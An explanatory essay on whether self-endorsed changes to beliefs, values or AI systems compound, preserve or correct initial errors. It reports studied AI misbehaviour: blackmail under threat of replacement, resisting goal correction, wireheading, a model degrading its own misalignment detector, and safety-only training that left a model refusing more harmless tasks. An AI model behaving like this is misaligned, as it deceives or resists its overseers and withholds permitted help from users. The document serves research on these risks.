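# How reflective self-modification amplifies initial mistakes in belief and value

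## What it means for a mistake to grow through self-approval

Reflective self-modification happens when a person, a group or an AI system changes its own beliefs, values or way of deciding, and uses the ones it already has to judge the change. This is unavoidable, since nobody can judge their opinions without relying on some of them. It usually does no harm, but it can when the standard and the thing being revised share a flaw. For example, a cook with a dulled sense of salt tastes the soup, finds it bland and adds more salt. Over many rounds, such a flaw might grow, stay the same or shrink, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

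Self-endorsement is approval by the same mind or system that holds the belief or proposes the change. The judge is whatever determines which changes stay, such as a person, a committee, a computer model, or an exam.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a person who is at first indifferent to slavery, because the enslaved belong to another tribe, and later concludes that it matters. Any argument or novel that changed the person's mind had to appeal to sympathies the person already had. A political party that sets its doctrine by congress does something similar as a group. Delegates judge each amendment by the programme they already accept, and most of the people who found last year's programme intolerable have left the party.

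The process is more literal with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, gave a model a document describing how it should behave. The model wrote ethical dilemmas and marking schemes for them, marked its own answers, and then trained on the answers with the best marks.

Each of these becomes a loop once the output of one round feeds into the next. The changed person hears the next argument, the party's new programme affects who turns up next year, and the retrained model marks the next batch.

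### The arithmetic of a loop

The simplest model of such a loop has one line:

next error = gain × present error + new error per round

The gain is the factor by which each round multiplies the existing error. The new error is the amount each round adds, regardless of the existing error. If the gain is *g*, the new error is *b* and the starting error is *e*, then after *n* rounds the error is *gⁿe* + *b*(1 + *g* + … + *gⁿ⁻¹*). For example, a starting error of 0.1 could stand for one wrong answer in ten.

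| Gain | New error per round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | amplification |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | steady accumulation |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | persistence |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | persistence, with correction at work |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | correction |

In the amplifying loop, existing error produces more error, so the amount added grows from 0.02 in the first round to about 0.10 in the tenth. In the accumulating loop, every round adds the same 0.02, and the total rises only because nothing removes the old mistakes. In the loop with gain 0.8 and new error 0.02, the total stays constant at 0.1 because each round removes a fifth of the existing error and adds the same amount of new error. This resting level is *b*/(1 − *g*), and the loop moves toward it from any starting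 point. An initial error of 0.5 falls to 0.14 after ten rounds, while a loop that starts with no error still reaches 0.09 because the process keeps making new mistakes.

In the column for one round, amplification and accumulation both give 0.12, so an experiment with one round cannot distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues trained for one round and left further rounds to future work, so their large improvement shows the size of the first step but not how later steps would compare.

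In real loops, the gain can change as the error grows, and an error measured as a share of wrong answers cannot exceed 1. New errors may also go in different directions and partly cancel out. With a gain of 1 and steps of 0.02 that go up or down at random, the typical distance from the start after ten rounds is about 0.06, compared with 0.2 if every step goes the same way. Both cases count as drift, which means cumulative movement away from the starting point, whether or not the steps share a direction.

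The formula also misses damage that reduces the variety of answers without changing their average. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8, discuss it, and then rate it 4, 5 and 6. The average is still 5, so an error measured on the average has not changed, but most of the disagreement is gone. Language models can lose variety too. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes text that models generate without any prompt as concentrated on the outputs they already assign the highest probability. Unusual answers become scarcer, including some that were right. When models train over generations on earlier models' output, the loss of accuracy and of rare cases is called model collapse.

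### Stable and correct are different things

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis examined how much a view's approval of itself should count in its favor. He considered inductive methods, which are systematic rules for turning evidence into degrees of belief, and called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. An unreliable method can easily be immodest. Lewis illustrated this with a borrowed example of a fortune teller who checks whether crystal gazing is reliable by looking into the crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes."

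A method that fails the test, however, gives anyone who trusts it a reason to abandon it. Lewis compared it to a consumer magazine that rates a competing consumer magazine above itself, so a reader who trusts it ought to switch. Immodesty is therefore, in his phrase, a "necessary but not sufficient condition" of an adequate method. Trust in an immodest method can last whether or not the method deserves it.

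Lewis then tried the test on a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each adds λ imaginary observations to a sample, spread evenly over the *k* possible kinds of thing. If *sᵢ* of the *s* things in the sample belong to kind *i*, the probability that another thing belongs to kind *i* is (*sᵢ* + λ/*k*)/(*s* + λ). Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls and the first ball drawn is red. With λ = 2, the probability that another ball is red is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. With λ = 0, the probability is already 1 after one ball, which is complete certainty.

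Lewis proved that when accuracy is scored by squared error, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is λ = 0, which jumps to certainty and is a terrible choice on thin evidence. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis discussed Stephen Spielman's proposed repair, under which estimates of accuracy ignore circumstances the evidence has already excluded. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so testing for self-approval excludes none of them.

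In the loop, self-approval alone therefore predicts only that a mistake will persist. A view that passes its own review stays where it is, which is a gain of about 1. For the mistake to grow, either the judge has to favour candidates slightly more extreme than the current view, or the candidates have to lean that way before they are judged.

### Errors of belief, errors of value

Experiments can expose some errors, such as a false belief about an enzyme. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that makes overconfident predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix them whatever its goals are, since accurate forecasts help with almost any goal. But if its goal is to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will review that goal by its present preferences and predict that keeping it will lead to very tall cheesecakes. It will therefore keep the goal,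 and no failed experiment will give it a reason to do otherwise.

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws a slightly different line between what self-improvement corrects and what it preserves. A self-improving system should overcome its ignorance of general relativity or its weakness at poker as it becomes more capable, but it should keep its goals. The entry also includes prior probabilities (the odds the system assigns before seeing any evidence) and decision theory (the rule it uses to get from beliefs and goals to a choice) among the things that persist, though a newcomer might class both as beliefs. A system with a strange prior will judge by that prior when it designs a successor, and will build the prior (or a version updated on the evidence) into it, so evidence won't correct every error of belief either.

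A reply to the entry proposes building a system that defers to the judgments people would make, including after reflection. That would turn part of the value problem back into a factual one, because evidence could show that the system was wrong about what people think. The objection in the same exchange is that the system might learn a model of human approval that fits every case in training but fails on an exotic case once the system is powerful.

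Philosophers also disagree about what it means for something to contradict a value. On one account, there are moral facts, and the person who changed their mind about slavery got closer to them. On another, a value can be mistaken only if it conflicts with something else its holder cares about, or would care about after reflection. The supplement describes the person's change of mind as a change in whom they ultimately care about, not merely in their strategy or predictions. Before the change, the person could have foreseen it and considered it corruption.

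To quantify a mistake, researchers have to choose a standard and measure distance from it. Zhang and colleagues used tests of misbehaviour. In one, set in invented scenarios, an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail, leaks or murder. The average rate at which the model did such things fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent after training. That is a large correction by the test's standard, but the test doesn't measure whether the document behind the training had the right values in it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce a document with flawed or narrow values.

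A view can also become more extreme without becoming more wrong, so a study that measures only how far people's views moved can't show whether a mistake grew. In the eighteenth century, someone who went from mild unease about slavery to demanding its immediate abolition had moved to the edge of respectable opinion, but almost everyone now thinks they had moved toward the right answer. The same can happen with factual beliefs. If the true value of a quantity is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a committee's average guess goes from 6 to 7.5, the guess is further from the middle of the scale but closer to the truth.

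SIGMA contains a small example of the difficulty. One version of the behaviour document had safety principles but nothing about being helpful. Training on it reduced misbehaviour more than training on any other version, but the model's score on a set of harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Someone who cares only about safety would call that progress, while a company with customers might think the model had become too cautious.

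### How far models now write and grade their own training data

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, so a few terms need defining. A model's weights are the many numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, and changing it changes the answer but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples or preferences. A model used as a judge scores or ranks candidate answers in place of a human marker. Synthetic data is text that models write for use in training.

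By 2026 this was ordinary industrial practice. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to write synthetic data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. Anthropic's model reports (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 list synthetic data from other models among the training data. Models also do some of the examining. Another Claude model graded Sonnet 5.5's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests.

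Research systems go further. *It's All Training* (2026) introduced an open collection of purely synthetic text meant to cover a model's whole training, though people supplied the seed, 50,000 Wikipedia articles. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues supplied only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra," and a small Google model wrote problems and answers on each topic. The model kept a problem only if it reached the same answer in a fresh attempt and again after rewording the question, and it dropped problems it already solved every time. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 37.5 to 47.7 percent.

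This check misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Sick and colleagues concede that "consistent errors still enter training." How much training amplifies these errors seems to depend on the training method as well as on the errors themselves, though the evidence is one experiment on one small model. The researchers switched off the filters and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the answers, left it 4.4 points below its starting score. In their proposed method, only a second copy of the model sees the answer, and the first copy learns to match the second copy's word-by-word predictions. That model still finished 3.3 points above its starting score.

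*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) notes that a judge can agree with itself very reliably and still fail to reflect what people prefer. The paper had a model vote 32 times on each pair of answers and measured how often the votes agreed. To check a separate model that scored the final results, two authors labelled 50 comparisons per task by hand. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that if one model both produces the candidates and filters them, its systematic biases may grow.

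Few of these loops run without outside input. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and its definition allows for separate teacher models, checking programs and critics. People also still choose many of the loop's goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, but that humans were still better at deciding which problems to work on and which results to trust. The company said AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

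There are three main views of where such loops lead. The first is that self-approved change compounds mistakes, because a slightly wrong judge approves a slightly worse successor, which then becomes the judge. The second is that reflection preserves or corrects values, because an agent has reason to protect what it cares about and to fix whatever serves those values badly. The third is that neither outcome is the rule, and that the result depends on what the judge favours and which options it has to choose from.

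## The view that self-approved change compounds mistakes

The argument that self-approved change compounds mistakes has three premises. A system uses its present standards to decide how to revise itself. If those standards have a flaw, the system will approve some changes that share the flaw. The changed system then judges the next change. Together, these premises seem to imply that later versions of the system are worse judges than earlier ones, and approve changes that the earlier ones would have rejected.

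Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a version of this argument about AI in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with humans, whom evolution shaped to spread their genes. When people think about what they want, they consult their own preferences, and most would rather love a few children than spend their lives in sperm or egg donor clinics, so reflection doesn't lead them back to what evolution was selecting for. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's reflection to start from whatever preferences training left in it, and to lead away from its developers' intentions in the same way.

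Curiosity is one of their examples. Suppose developers manage to give an AI some curiosity, but no fondness for being curious. Curiosity is a rough rule for finding information that may turn out to be useful. Once the AI can calculate directly which questions are worth pursuing, it may conclude that it no longer needs the impulse and delete it. An AI that at first lacked only the fondness would then lack curiosity too.

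Forum discussions of value drift add that a mind may forget some of its values when it makes large, deliberate decisions about itself. People care about fun, for example, but there is little of it in moral philosophy papers, where writers have to justify every thought to strangers. An agent that designs its successor in that frame of mind could leave out values that guide its everyday behaviour, and the successor could then leave out more. Habits that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring power, would survive every round of redesign.

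These stories support the claim that small initial differences can lead to very different endpoints. That claim is weaker than amplification, because two AIs could end up far apart without either one's original flaw growing. Soares and Yudkowsky also expect the process to settle eventually into a "reflective equilibrium", where the AI's core preferences barely change. The loop's gain might be above 1 for a while and then fall to about 1, leaving the AI with roughly the preferences it had by then.

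### Schelling shifts

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) uses a story about Gandhi to show how one change can make someone a worse judge of the next. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he will still be a pacifist and can give the money to charity. He plans to stop after five pills, because 95 percent of his original pacifism is the lowest level at which he is sure he would stay peaceful. But when he decides whether to take the sixth pill, he has only 95 percent of that pacifism, and he now thinks 90 percent would be fine.

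*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, a forum essay from April 2018, applies the story to an AI that edits its own parameters. In this setting, a Schelling point is an arbitrary line that gains special weight as a place to stop. A Schelling shift happens when an agent changes a parameter without foreseeing that the change will make its next version more willing to change it again. In the essay's example, an agent is confident that it can safely reduce its adherence to a constraint to 95 percent of the original level. The next version makes another 5 percent cut from that lower level, which reduces adherence to 90.25 percent, a level the original agent would not have accepted.

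It matters how the allowance changes from one version to the next. The table extends the essay's example and Alexander's and adds a case in which each concession makes the next one larger.

| What each version gives up | Left after 1 round (%) | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of what remains (the essay) | 95 | 77 | 60 | 36 |
| 5 percent of the original level (Gandhi) | 95 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
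| a fifth more than the version before it | 95 | 63 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row shows amplification, since the losses in the other two just accumulate. The essay's definition describes an agent that grows more willing to change, but in its worked example the agent's willingness stays the same while its starting point moves. That is still enough to make Gandhi a murderer within twenty rounds.

The effects might also take a long time to appear. The essay describes a hypothetical agent that models human well-being slightly better by paying more attention to brain chemistry and less to purpose and meaning. Later versions take this further. Nothing looks wrong until a far more capable version can give everyone on Earth a euphoria drug.

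One commenter on the essay objected that almost any AI would want to avoid changes to its own values, so it would work on the problem without being told to. The argument that agents protect their goals starts the same way. The essay's author replied that an AI of roughly human ability could want to keep its values and still misjudge how a small adjustment would affect its later reasoning. Another commenter doubted that all drift is bad, since a value might change because it was a mistake that conflicted with the agent's other values.

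Alexander's own remedy is a fence, a limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. This works if Gandhi sees the danger before he takes any pills, but a Schelling shift is, by definition, one that the agent did not foresee.

### Where the argument could fail

A mind usually has more than one standard, and it can use one to find mistakes that another misses. An overconfident investor may also hate losing money, and the market determines his losses, whatever he thinks of his own skill. So even if people revise their views by their present standards, those standards can include checking whether a view worked.

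A flaw also has to affect how the change under review is judged before it can compound. A cook who can't taste salt properly may still be an excellent judge of when the potatoes are done. A flawed judge can also avoid approving bad changes by being so strict that it approves hardly any changes.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent and its proposed replacement as computer programs, and the judge as an automatic check that always reaches a verdict. It proves that, in the most general case, no such check can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else, so any check must either miss some improvements or accept some updates that aren't improvements. Suppose the current program fails at some task. For any check, there is a replacement that runs the check on itself, then fails at the task if the check accepts it and succeeds if the check rejects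 it, so either verdict is wrong. A check that rejects everything never lets a bad update through, but then the system never improves. Real updates are rarely this contrived, and Moser and colleagues present the theorem as a worst case.

A system can drift even when its judge is fixed, for example when the same set of tests is used in every round. Moser and colleagues constructed a case in which a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The starting program can do all ten tasks but is too slow on each, so it scores 0. Every update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another completely. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can do at all has fallen from ten to five. Each approval was correct by the benchmark's standard. The damage accumulates at one task per round rather than compounding, and a test with a longer time limit would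 reveal it.

Finally, an approved change might make the next judge better. An AI that gives itself a better memory may notice contradictions it used to miss, including some in its own values. Whether a self-modifying system can still learn from its mistakes depends on what it can turn into. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers a standard guarantee in learning theory that a model that fits enough examples will also do well on new ones from the same source, whatever the source is. The paper proves that this guarantee survives self-modification exactly when there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could become, where capacity means roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. Without a limit, an agent could keep enlarging itself because each enlargement fits the past data better, until it could fit anything, including noise.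 A good fit would then be no evidence that it would do well on new data. The later judge would be worse than the earlier one, and a cap on capacity would prevent this.

### Why a perfect maximiser loses nothing

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that can rewrite itself in any way at any time. At each step the agent acts and also picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. A utility function gives every situation a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, counting each step γ times as much as the step before. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. A score of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

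Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does next depends on how its designers told it to evaluate the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then. It makes the replacement, and from then on it doesn't matter to it how it plays.
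- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but overlooks that a rewritten version of itself would act differently. It is indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and foresees how the rewritten version would act. It sees that a version content with any result would win fewer games, and it leaves its utility function as it is.

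Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent chooses perfectly at the start, every policy it later adopts is as good as its first, judged by its original utility function. In symbols, *Q*₁(*h*, *πₜ*) = *Q*₁(*h*, *π*₁), where *h* is what has happened so far, *πₜ* is the policy at step *t*, and *Q*₁ is the expected future value according to the original utility function.

The proof starts by supposing that the present policy chooses perfectly. A successor that would choose badly after some possible observation could not make up for this elsewhere, because the present policy is already the best possible after every observation. Picking that successor would therefore lower the expected value today, so a perfect chooser would not pick it. The successor it does pick must also choose perfectly, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor.

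Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological," and that performance is good only as judged by the agent's first utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. An initial mistake in the agent's values persists through every self-modification but doesn't grow.

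The compounding argument assumes that a realistic agent revises itself by its present standards, that its flawed values approve successors with the same flaw, and that each successor judges the next. All three premises can be true while the later judges are no worse than the first, so mistakes compound only if something else also goes wrong.

### How a small error in choosing can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found something that can. They kept the same model but allowed the agent to choose imperfectly. Their agent may start with a plan whose expected value falls short of the best possible by up to ε. They then asked how much of its future value the agent might be losing by the time it reaches step *t*. On average over what might happen up to then, the loss is at most

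min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

To prove this, suppose the agent at step *t* loses δ of the value still available to it. The agent at step 1 discounts value from step *t* onward by γ^(*t*−1), so it counts this as a loss of γ^(*t*−1)δ. Its total shortfall is at most ε, so γ^(*t*−1)δ ≤ ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(*t*−1). The other bound in the formula, 1/(1 − γ), is the maximum total value, so no agent can lose more than that.

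With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent starts within 1 percent of the best possible value of 10. The limit on its loss then rises as follows:

| Step | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 2.36 | 6.77 | 10 |

By step 45 the agent may be losing all the value it has left, and Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can do about this badly. Suppose there are two actions, a good one worth 1 per step and a bad one worth 0. Each policy is replaced by the next in a fixed chain, and the policies choose the good action for 44 steps and the bad action forever after. Seen from step 1, the plan loses about 0.097 in value, which is within the allowed 0.1. At step 45 the agent could still get 10 units of value, but it will get none of them.

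Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same ε, the limit reaches its maximum of 2 at step 6 when γ = 0.5, but doesn't reach its maximum of 100 until step 689 when γ = 0.99.

The limit grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, or about 1.11 when γ is 0.9. This resembles a gain above 1, but in the example the growth comes from discounting, not from judges getting worse because an earlier judge approved a flaw. The failure at step 45 is there from the beginning, and the first policy accepts it because step 45 is so heavily discounted at the start. Someone who signs a ruinous contract because it takes effect in forty years makes the same kind of mistake.

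The guarantee of being within ε of the best covers only the agent's first choice. If every later version were also within ε when it chose, the loss would never exceed ε at any step. The theorem therefore limits how bad things can get if later versions choose worse, but it doesn't explain why they would. Anyone who argues that mistakes compound still has to give a reason, such as a Schelling shift.

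Tětek and colleagues point out that a loss this late doesn't matter to someone who really cares less about the distant future, since the total loss as seen from the start is still at most ε. But it matters a great deal if the designers included discounting only to make the calculations manageable and do care what happens at step 45.

### Errors of value and belief stay bounded

The other half of the paper goes against the compounding view. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have mistaken values or beliefs. For these agents, the possible loss doesn't grow with time, and being able to rewrite themselves doesn't increase it.

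An agent whose utility function is off by at most ε in any situation can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of ε per step, discounted by γ, adds up to an error of at most ε/(1 − γ) in the value of a whole plan. The agent might overrate a poor plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so the loss can be twice as large. For example, suppose one action is worth 1 per step and another is worth 0.8, but the agent thinks both are worth 0.9. It may pick the poorer one every time. With γ = 0.9, it then loses 2 out of a possible 10, and the loss it faces is the same at step 4,500 as at step 45.

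The loss of an agent with mistaken beliefs also has a fixed limit, though not necessarily a small one. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by at most ε, it can lose at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 9.5 out of 10, and Tětek and colleagues describe a case in which the agent would actually lose about 6.4. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the limit to about 1.7. For an agent with the wrong discount factor, they also found a limit that doesn't grow.

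In this model, an initial mistake in belief or value can do serious harm from the first day, but self-modification does not increase that harm. Only errors in choosing can grow. This counts against the view that reflection must turn slightly wrong values into very wrong ones.

One defence of the compounding view remains. ε is the largest error the utility function makes in any situation, including ones that have never come up. An AI whose values match human values in everyday life but go badly wrong in some exotic future therefore has a large ε. The theorem allows such an AI to lose nearly everything, and the loss may look like drift to observers even though its values never changed.

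Several of the paper's assumptions make the growth of errors in choosing look worse than it might be in practice. The results describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that real decline could be much slower. They treat ε as a hard limit on the error, but real errors would probably vary, with large ones less common. The paper also assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any moment, and that nobody outside can correct its goals, knowledge or behaviour. The agent has no explicit knowledge of how error-prone it is, and Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent with such knowledge would be more reluctant to modify itself.

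Discounting matters most, because the exponential comes directly from dividing by γ^(*t*−1). Tětek and colleagues would like to see the same problem worked out over a fixed period without discounting. By the reasoning in their proof, a plan within ε of the best at the start could then lose no more than ε on average at any later step, because a late loss would count in full from the beginning.

### Random drift

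A system's values might also change without any decision to change them. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI that starts out aligned (having the goals its developers intended) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep using fixed, unreliable tests to select for alignment.

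The argument compares alignment to a warm pot in a cold room, because alignment is a very specific state and random changes will tend to lead out of it. Developers can find and fix the misalignment that their tests detect, but misalignment that the tests miss remains and gradually becomes more common. Clymer and colleagues point out a problem with their own argument. Misalignment that hides from every test is also a very specific state, so it is unclear why random changes would lead there. The argument holds only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and the researchers knew of no experiment that had tested this.

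In a simulation of 10,000 agents, all were aligned at first but differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy their drift was to detect. The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it dropped about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. Agents that drifted quickly were caught and removed, which left the slow ones. But when few agents in the starting population were slow to drift, a lot of hidden misalignment built up before the decline levelled off.

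The other simulation by Clymer and colleagues comes closer to the idea of a judge that gets worse. It trains a four-parameter model in small steps, and one of the parameters makes the misalignment detector understate misalignment. Whenever the detector flags a problem, training makes the model more aligned but also makes the detector a little less likely to flag the next one. Over time the detector registers full alignment while the model becomes more and more misaligned. But when they added a penalty for distorting the detector, because a real model might need the same internal machinery for useful work, the model stayed aligned.

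Clymer and colleagues' experiment with real language models was largely inconclusive. They fine-tuned two models and tested them on email scenarios in which obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or not much of a problem, though they consider it plausible for more powerful systems.

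### Do language models question their own priorities?

A 2024 study of what its researchers called counterfactual priority change examined whether the leading language models of the time would step back from a task and question their own priorities, and how unstable their preferences were. Larger and more capable models were more likely to question their priorities and had less stable preferences. The researchers took this as a sign that future models might have trouble keeping their values stable when reflecting on them.

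Later results on preferences suggest the opposite. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how often models' preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models had cycles less often. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found the same pattern on a set of Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Some weaker models favour options in a certain position, which produces cycles. Without the models that did this strongly, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and −0.25 on a set of work tasks, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

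Consistent preferences can still be mistaken, and none of these tests let a model act on its preferences by changing itself. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) did let models rewrite their own prompts over many rounds, and found that some values stayed very stable across 54 runs.

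## The view that reflection preserves or corrects values

People who expect reflection to be safe may believe either of two claims. The preservation claim is that an agent that can foresee the effects of a change will refuse any change that would alter its goals. The correction claim is that people who reflect will find and remove the mistakes in their values. The two claims are in tension, because an agent that perfectly protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them.

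### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any capable AI will try to protect its utility function from modification, because it chooses actions by how well they serve its current goals and judges changes to itself the same way. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's present standards, that one change would ruin its whole future. An improvement such as a faster algorithm would also have lasting effects, so Omohundro expects the agent to want to improve itself, but to study itself carefully first. He also expects it to want to state its goals explicitly, because later versions will modify themselves too.

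Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function could reward it for having a different utility function. The function could take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the agent could deter rivals by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting them know about it. The third seems the least exotic. If deterrence failed, the agent would be left with a real desire to retaliate, even when doing so harmed it.

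*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) argues that an AI has good reason not to build a more capable successor until it can ensure that the successor shares its goals. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and during training it comes to care about bending metal into the shape of paper clips. If it trained a more capable successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to care about casting instead. The developers would get more paper clips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted. It can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

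Salib also expects AIs to understand the danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can do it safely. Most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, if AIs could influence it. There is little sign of this so far, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. But people direct that work, so it is weak evidence of what an AI would choose for itself.

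An agent preserves its values only if it foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goals, as Everitt and colleagues proved for agents that choose perfectly. An agent in the middle of a Schelling shift lacks that foresight. Preservation, when it works, also protects mistaken values. In Salib's example, the developers wanted paper clips but the agent came to love bending, and preservation would protect that love.

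### How a clash of opinions can expose a prejudice

An agent with one consistent utility function has nothing to check it against. People have many values that were never designed to fit together, and a conflict between them can be a clue that one is wrong. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. They have a reason to give up one of the preferences, but they can't tell which one from the circle alone.

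Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how to settle such conflicts. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 for rules of inference. People amend a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

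The method starts from considered judgments, which are moral opinions people form when they are informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible on reflection, and they continue until their principles and judgments fit together.

Edward gives the example of a university that fires a man called John-Peter for having a tattoo, although his job doesn't depend on not having one. Suppose a manager is sure that this was wrong, but also thinks a shop may turn away applicants because of their skin colour if customers would feel uneasy. The manager's reflection might go like this:

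1. The manager explains the judgment about John-Peter with a principle: employers shouldn't reject people for features of their appearance that don't affect the job.
2. This principle also condemns the shop, so the manager has to revise something.
3. The manager suggests that uneasy customers make skin colour relevant to the job. But John-Peter's students may have felt uneasy about his tattoo, and then the university would have been right to fire him.
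4. The manager tries restricting the principle to tattoos. The obvious difference is that people choose their tattoos and don't choose their skin colour, which makes the shop look worse.
5. The manager gives up the opinion about the shop and recognises it as a prejudice.

Edward uses the tattoo for a slightly different purpose. Rawls sets aside judgments in which people have a personal stake, which could exclude a person of colour's judgment that racial discrimination is wrong. That person can instead start from the tattoo, where they have less at stake, and arrive at a principle that also covers skin colour.

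However, the manager could also have restored consistency at step 3 by deciding that the university was right. The principle and the judgments would have fit together just as well, but a prejudice against one group would have become a prejudice against two. Consistency alone therefore allows a mistake to grow as well as shrink. The manager avoided the larger prejudice by being more confident about John-Peter than about the shop.

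Rawls and Norman Daniels therefore recommended a wide reflective equilibrium over a narrow one, in which people find principles that match their existing opinions and tidy up a few irregularities. To reach a wide equilibrium, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The manager would have to hear the best case against the shop, and might check whether the customers mind.

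Daniels added that these background theories need some support beyond the opinions they are used to defend. Suppose someone thinks nobody should be very badly off. They defend this with the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. If they believe the theory about responsibility only because they already thought nobody should be very badly off, they have counted one opinion twice. Without Daniels's condition, wide reflection could become an elaborate way for people to endorse what they already believe.

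### Coherent but wrong

In the 1970s, critics objected that bad opinions can still be bad after a person makes them consistent. Richard Brandt asked why a coherent set of moral convictions should be more credible than a coherent set of fictions. Peter Singer suggested that many everyday moral judgments are left over from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. Fitting principles to such judgments would preserve the errors and make them seem justified.

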